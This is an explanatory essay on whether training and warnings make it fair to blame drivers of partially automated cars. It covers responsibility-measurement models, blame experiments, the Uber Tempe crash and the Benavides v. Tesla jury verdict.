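The argument for making training compulsory is that voluntary material tends to reach people who are already careful. Owners who have never opened the manual probably don't look for training on the carmaker's website either. However, how the training is delivered may matter as much as whether it is required. Most drivers in the AAA Foundation's road study took the voluntary lessons offered along their route. They had volunteered for a study, so ordinary owners would probably complete fewer, but a lesson that starts in the car still seems likely to reach more people than one they have to look for.

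Mandatory training also has drawbacks. Drivers who must complete a lesson before using a feature they have paid for will treat it as something to get through, and they can find the answers to a fixed quiz online. Passing may make some drivers overconfident. A longer course could be even less worthwhile, because nobody has shown that its benefits last until a rare emergency. The existing evidence therefore doesn't justify making every buyer spend an afternoon in a simulator.

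The evidence better supports a modest requirement that Level 2 cars give each new driver a built-in lesson of a few minutes, and a shorter one when an update changes what the driver has to do. The lesson should focus on the driver's role and have drivers practise a few decisions about when to take over, since the Massachusetts and Toronto experiments found changes in behaviour with those approaches. The cost would be low enough that even a small reduction in crashes could justify it. Regulators would still need to require cars to monitor drivers' attention and block use of the system on unsuitable roads, because some drivers will forget or ignore the lesson.

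There appear to be no published data on whether education plans, compulsory videos or acceptance screens have reduced crashes. A carmaker that updates its cars over the air could produce such data quite easily by sending a new lesson to a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the two halves for several months. Crashes might be too rare to show a difference at first, so the company would also have to count how often drivers look away for several seconds or try to switch the system on where the car blocks it. Counting only attention alerts would be a poor measure because drivers learn how to silence them.

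## Does being told you are responsible make it fair to hold you responsible?

A driver who has agreed to Tesla's terms, which say she remains responsible for the car, can hardly claim later that nobody told her. But whether she deserves blame for a crash also depends on whether she could have prevented it. Agreeing does not give her more time to react or make her better at watching a car that rarely makes a mistake.

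### Duty, awareness, ability and blame

People use the word "responsible" for several different things. Suppose a driver's Level 2 car fails to detect a lorry across the road:

| | What it means here | What a reminder does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned duty | The driver has to watch the road and brake for the lorry | Nothing |
| Awareness | She knows that this is her job | Increases it, at least for a while |
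| Ability | She can see the lorry in time and knows how to respond | Little or nothing |
| Blame | Other people hold her at fault if the car crashes | May increase it |

Reminding a driver that she is responsible can indirectly improve her ability to respond to hazards. If the reminder persuades her to put her phone away, she will probably see a lorry sooner. But it cannot slow down a sudden swerve or make an empty motorway less monotonous.

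As in the theory of meaningful human control, people deserve blame for failing to prevent something only if they could have known what to do and were able to do it. Reminding a driver that she is responsible gives her the knowledge but not the ability. If she could not have prevented a crash, blaming her for it is unfair, however clear the reminder was.

Suppose two drivers have read the same warning and are both watching the road. One car drifts out of its lane over four seconds, while the other swerves into a barrier in half a second, before almost anyone could react. Both drivers have the same duty and know it, but only the first has time to act.

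It is harder to judge a driver who had time to respond but whose attention had drifted after 40 quiet minutes. She could have looked at the road at any given moment, which makes her seem careless. But few people can watch an uneventful road for hours without a lapse, so perhaps the task was beyond her. Much of the disagreement about blame is over which of these descriptions to accept.

One argument traces the driver's responsibility back to her decision to switch the system on, much as a drunk driver's responsibility is traced back to the decision to drink. But a drunk driver knows that alcohol impairs driving, while this driver may not know how badly people supervise automation, and she won't learn it from a warning to "stay alert". The argument would be stronger if the reminder also included an explanation that her attention will probably drift.

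### How much does the human contribute?

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a person and a machine do together. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, which is the set of duties assigned to someone, from causal responsibility, which is that person's actual influence on the outcome. Their measure covers only the second:

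Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the action that the person and the machine end up taking, and *Y* is everything the machine has sensed, concluded and chosen. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the machine's output. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the human. The human's share is 0 if the machine's output determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of that output.

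Suppose a car sounds an alert at half the junctions on a route. The driver brakes at nine out of ten junctions with an alert, and at one out of ten without. Overall she brakes at half the junctions, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once we know whether the alert sounded, the remaining uncertainty is

−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is therefore 0.47 / 1, or 47%. It changes with how often she goes against the alert, assuming she does so equally often in both directions:

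| How often the driver acts against the car's signal | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1 junction in 100 | 8% |
| 1 junction in 10 | 47% |
| Every other junction, at random | 100% |

The last row shows why this is not a measure of good driving. Somebody who brakes at random gets the highest possible score. A driver who checks every junction carefully and always finds that the car is right gets 0%, although she would have braked if it had been wrong. The measure also averages over many situations, so a driver who saves a life by stepping in at one junction in ten thousand would score close to zero. A low score therefore does not excuse a driver who ignored the lorry. Douer and Meyer also leave time out of their model, and lack of time often prevents a driver from acting.

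The measure is more useful as a check on designers who claim that a human is in control. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, an operator decides whether to approve targets picked by an automated weapon. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, a rational operator's share of the responsibility falls below 20%, even though the operator makes every final decision.

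### Do people feel as responsible as they are?

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares the model with the behaviour of 60 students doing a simplified quality-control job. The students saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject those that probably came from a taller, "defective" group. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. The researchers made the job easier for half of the students by reducing the overlap between the two groups of rectangles. Each student judged 100 rectangles with a more accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one.

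The students then rated how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer turned the answers into a score for felt responsibility:

| Student | System | Share if the student used the system perfectly | Actual share | Felt responsibility, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
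| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Felt responsibility followed roughly the same pattern as the students' actual share. The students performed well, except for the less accurate group working with the more accurate system. That group should have left nearly everything to the light but kept overruling it, and would have done better by copying it. Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024), in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?*, describe a similar bias, in which people overestimate their own contribution and underestimate the automation's.

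However, the students were rating how much they had contributed, not whether they would accept blame for a mistake. They also answered a question closer to blame, about whether a human using the system "remains responsible" for the classification. The average answer was 5.9 out of 7 for the less accurate system. For the more accurate one, it was 5.0 in one group of students and 4.3 in the other. The students thought a human was less responsible when the system was more accurate, even though the human had the final say with both systems.

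If drivers react in the same way, they will feel less responsible as Level 2 cars improve, although their duty to supervise will stay the same. The students' opinion of the system also explained their felt responsibility better than their actual share did. A car that seems capable may therefore make a driver feel less responsible even if it is no safer.

Psychologists often explain this through the sense of agency, the feeling that one is starting and controlling an action. George and colleagues review earlier research in which this feeling declined as automation increased. They add that people who don't feel they caused an action are less likely to accept moral responsibility for its results. The Delft drivers still felt fairly responsible, but they faced a collision in every automated drive.

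There may also be a social explanation. People who share a job with others tend to feel less responsible for it, a phenomenon called diffusion of responsibility. *Check the box!*, a paper about software that helps employers choose job applicants, points out that this also happens when people share a job with a machine.

Gustav Erhardsson and Linnéa Lidander (2020) studied drivers' feelings of responsibility in *Who's in charge?*, a master's thesis with Volvo. They reanalysed an earlier Volvo study and interviewed frequent users of an automated system. What drivers felt responsible for depended on their surroundings, how much control they had, their trust in the automation and their experience of it.

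Some drivers felt responsible for monitoring situations they trusted the car less to handle. That is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves them least attentive to failures they do not expect. Erhardsson and Lidander also designed symbols to show drivers when they were responsible, and concluded that a symbol alone was not enough.

### Whom do people blame?

Other people are much less forgiving than drivers might expect. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 licensed drivers online for *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, and 238 passed the attention checks. Each read one of five versions of a story about Robyn, whose car had been driving well for a long time. The car then encountered a situation it did not recognise and alerted her to take over immediately. She failed to take over, and the car crashed.

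In one version, Robyn was watching the road with full attention. In the others, she was choosing a podcast, reading news articles, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware she was of the situation, whether she could take control successfully, and how responsible she, the car and the manufacturer each were for the crash.

| Comparison | Difference in rating | 99% confidence interval |
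|---|---|---|
| Robyn's awareness when distracted, compared with attentive | 31 points lower | 26 to 35 lower |
| Robyn's responsibility when distracted, compared with attentive | 10 points higher | 0.3 to 21.5 higher |
| The car's responsibility, compared with Robyn's | 65 points lower | 51 to 80 lower |
| The manufacturer's responsibility, compared with Robyn's | 56 points lower | 36 to 70 lower |

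Participants understood that Robyn, the driver, was less able to take control when she was distracted. But those who rated her ability lower did not hold her less responsible or shift the blame to the car or its maker. Participants blamed her the most even when she had done everything a reminder could prompt her to do.

Some of these judgements are easy to defend. If Robyn could not respond because she had chosen to read the news, her inability was her own fault, and there is no reason for it to reduce the blame. This defence does not work for a mind that wandered by itself, yet participants blamed Robyn about equally for both kinds of distraction. (The difference was 4 points and could be due to chance.)

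The paper's full title describes the crashes as ones that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", which is stronger than what participants read. The stories did not include how many seconds Robyn had or whether an alert driver would have avoided the crash, so participants may have assumed that she had a fair chance. Most also had little relevant experience, since 201 of the 250 people recruited rarely or never drove partly automated cars, and Beckers and colleagues did not tell them how poorly people supervise automation. The few who mentioned human limitations, such as slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible. Explaining those limitations to the public might change how people assign blame, but Beckers and colleagues did not test this.

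People do not seem to blame humans simply for being human. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people. The studies described humans and machines that each either followed or broke a norm, in settings that included automated driving. Participants blamed whichever one had broken the norm, and they blamed humans and machines to a similar degree. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

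This suggests another explanation for the results of the Robyn experiment. Everyone knows drivers are supposed to watch the road, so Robyn seems to have broken a rule. There is no equally familiar rule about how much warning a car should give. If carmakers had a well-known duty to give drivers, say, ten seconds, an immediate takeover request might look like the carmaker's violation instead of hers.

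### The case for holding drivers to their duty

Many participants who blamed Robyn gave reasons that deserve a serious answer. They argued that she chose to buy or drive the car and that the manual told her what it required. Adults accept demanding duties in other parts of life, and we usually respect their choice by holding them to it. For example, a lorry driver who agrees to a night shift cannot use the difficulty of staying awake as an excuse.

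The philosopher Sven Nyholm gives this view some support in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017). He argues that we should think of automated cars as acting in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, rather than independently, so there is less reason to fear that nobody will be responsible when the cars cause harm. On his account, a driver who switches the system on remains part of everything it does.

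But the driver is only one of the people to whom Nyholm's argument applies. Engineers and managers also shape what the car does, and they know far more about its failures. How much a driver's consent counts also depends on what she understood when she gave it. If she knew that she had to supervise the car, but not that it misses some stationary vehicles or that her attention would fade, she accepted a much easier job than the one she has.

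Another reason for assigning responsibility to drivers is deterrence. A driver who expects to pay for a crash, or go to prison for it, may leave her phone in her bag. Deterrence can justify a rule even if some of the people punished under it were unlucky, and it protects pedestrians, who did not agree to the risk.

Deterrence works only on things that people can choose, though. It may stop drivers from reading the news at the wheel, but it cannot stop their minds from wandering without their noticing or make them react faster than they are able to. Deterrence should also apply to carmakers, because a company has less reason to pay for a better camera or to block the system on unsuitable roads if drivers bear the whole cost of every crash.

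A clear warning makes it fairer to blame a driver for misuse she could have avoided, but it does much less to justify blaming her for failures that an attentive driver would also have missed.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can play a similar role when complex systems fail. They take the blame for events they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

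One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter. Early headlines nevertheless attributed the accident to human error.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. News reports concentrated on the pilots.

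Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. The same could happen when a Level 2 car meets every alert requirement but its driver still reacts too late.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks it also mattered that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, when fault had already been attributed to the manufacturer. Elish's examples show how blame can fall on the nearest person, but a handful of chosen cases cannot show how often this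 happens. They also concern public perceptions more than legal liability.

### A trained operator in Arizona

Elish also discusses the crash on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was supposed to drive itself along a fixed route while an operator in the driver's seat supervised it. The operator's duty was therefore close to that of a Level 2 driver, except that she was paid to supervise the car.

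The final investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), established what happened in the last few seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected the pedestrian but did not recognise her as one |
| 1.2 seconds | The car determined that a collision was imminent, but its design ruled out emergency braking |
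| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | She began to steer |

The operator's phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip. NTSB investigators found that she would have had a clear view of the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had trained the operator in a programme that lasted at least three weeks and covered the system's limits. On a closed course, trainees practised watching for jaywalking pedestrians, represented by motorised dummies. The company taught operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and it could dismiss them for using a phone. She had since completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge of the system as a factor.

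Uber's supervision of her was much weaker. A camera recorded her throughout, but the company rarely checked operators' recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched hers before the crash. In its checks between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber had also removed a safeguard, the second operator in each car, less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise still used two. When Uber's system was driving, it also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. In simulations described by the NTSB, that braking would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

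The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to address their complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. This partly fits Elish's account, because the only person the criminal courts punished was the one nearest the crash. But the operator was at fault as well as the company, because she knew her duty, had time to carry it out and chose to stream a programme instead.

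The case also shows the risk of relying on training. The operator had far more training than any car buyer will get, was paid for the work, and could be dismissed. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time, so that safety would not depend on one person staying alert through a seventy-fourth uneventful lap.

### A jury divides the fault

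Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely than criminal ones. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

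Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and had accepted his duty to supervise. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. They also pointed out that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla:

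| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for both plaintiffs | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | about $43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | about $243 million |

Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury held McGee mainly responsible, much as participants in the Robyn experiment held Robyn mainly responsible. But after hearing weeks of evidence about how Tesla designed and described the system, the jurors also found the company partly at fault, even though McGee had agreed to supervise the system. Their verdict does not bind other juries, and another jury might divide the fault differently if the driver had been watching the road when the car failed.
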